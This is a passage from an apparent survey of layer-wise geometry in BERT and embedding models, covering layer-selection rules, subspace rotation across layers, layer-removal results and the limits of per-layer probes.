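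| Rule for choosing a layer | Average gain over the last layer | Choice among the three best layers |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer, known from labels | 3.00 points | 100% |
| Combined index | 1.20 | 52% |
| Number of effective directions | 0.45 | 43% |
| Always the last layer | 0 | 39% |
| Lowest anisotropy | −0.88 | 39% |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.90 | 35% |

Geometry therefore predicts the best layer modestly well. The index chose the best layer in 29% of cases, compared with 24% for always choosing the last layer. Removing its preference for depth reduced its gain from 1.20 to 0.73 points, so the geometric terms contribute something. The main comparison doesn't include a rule that always chooses the layer at 80% depth, so it doesn't show how much the geometric terms add to a good fixed choice. Anisotropy and intrinsic dimension, two of the most studied properties of BERT's space, were each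 worse guides on their own than always choosing the last layer.

Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, studied 31 models on 30 tasks. At each layer, they took the subspace formed by the main directions of variation across many texts, and measured how far it turned from one layer to the next. In the 13 encoders adapted to produce text embeddings, such as E5 and BGE, the subspace's path bent most sharply 56% of the way through the layers, compared with 89% in embedding models built on decoders and 78% in ordinary decoders. Because the measurement tracks the whole subspace, it doesn't show where the paths of single tokens turn.

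Their scores rank models rather than layers. Among 25 embedding models, those whose subspace moved further between input and output tended to perform better, with an average rank correlation of 0.64. This distance combines the angles of all the directions in the subspace, so it tends to grow with the number of directions. If every angle were 60°, doubling that number would make the distance 41% larger. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect how many directions a model uses.

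Jiang and colleagues also removed layers from five models, two of them encoders. When they removed the 5% of eligible layers where the subspace moved and bent least, the average loss was 2.1%, compared with 4.8% for layers chosen at random. When they removed 20%, the loss was 21.3%, compared with 12.1% for random choices. A layer can therefore be necessary even if it barely moves the main subspace.

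### What a gradual shift implies about the path

Even if the layers followed the order of linguistic analysis perfectly, we could infer little about the shape of a token's path. A probe uses only some directions in the hidden state space, and a path can move steadily along those while zigzagging in the others. *Open Sesame (2019)* describes BERT as gradually replacing positional information with hierarchical features from layer to layer, which could happen along a smooth path or a jagged one.

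A probe's prediction can change suddenly even if the hidden state's path has no sharp turn. The hidden state for "Toronto" could move in a straight line from the region for places to the region for organisations, and the prediction would change where it crossed the boundary.

Researchers also usually train a new probe for each layer or set of layers. Like centred kernel alignment, this approach doesn't detect a rotation of all the hidden states, because the new probe can rotate with them. Applying one fixed probe to every layer would reveal the rotation and show how much of each step between layers is along the directions for part of speech or word sense, and how much is in directions that don't affect the probe's output.
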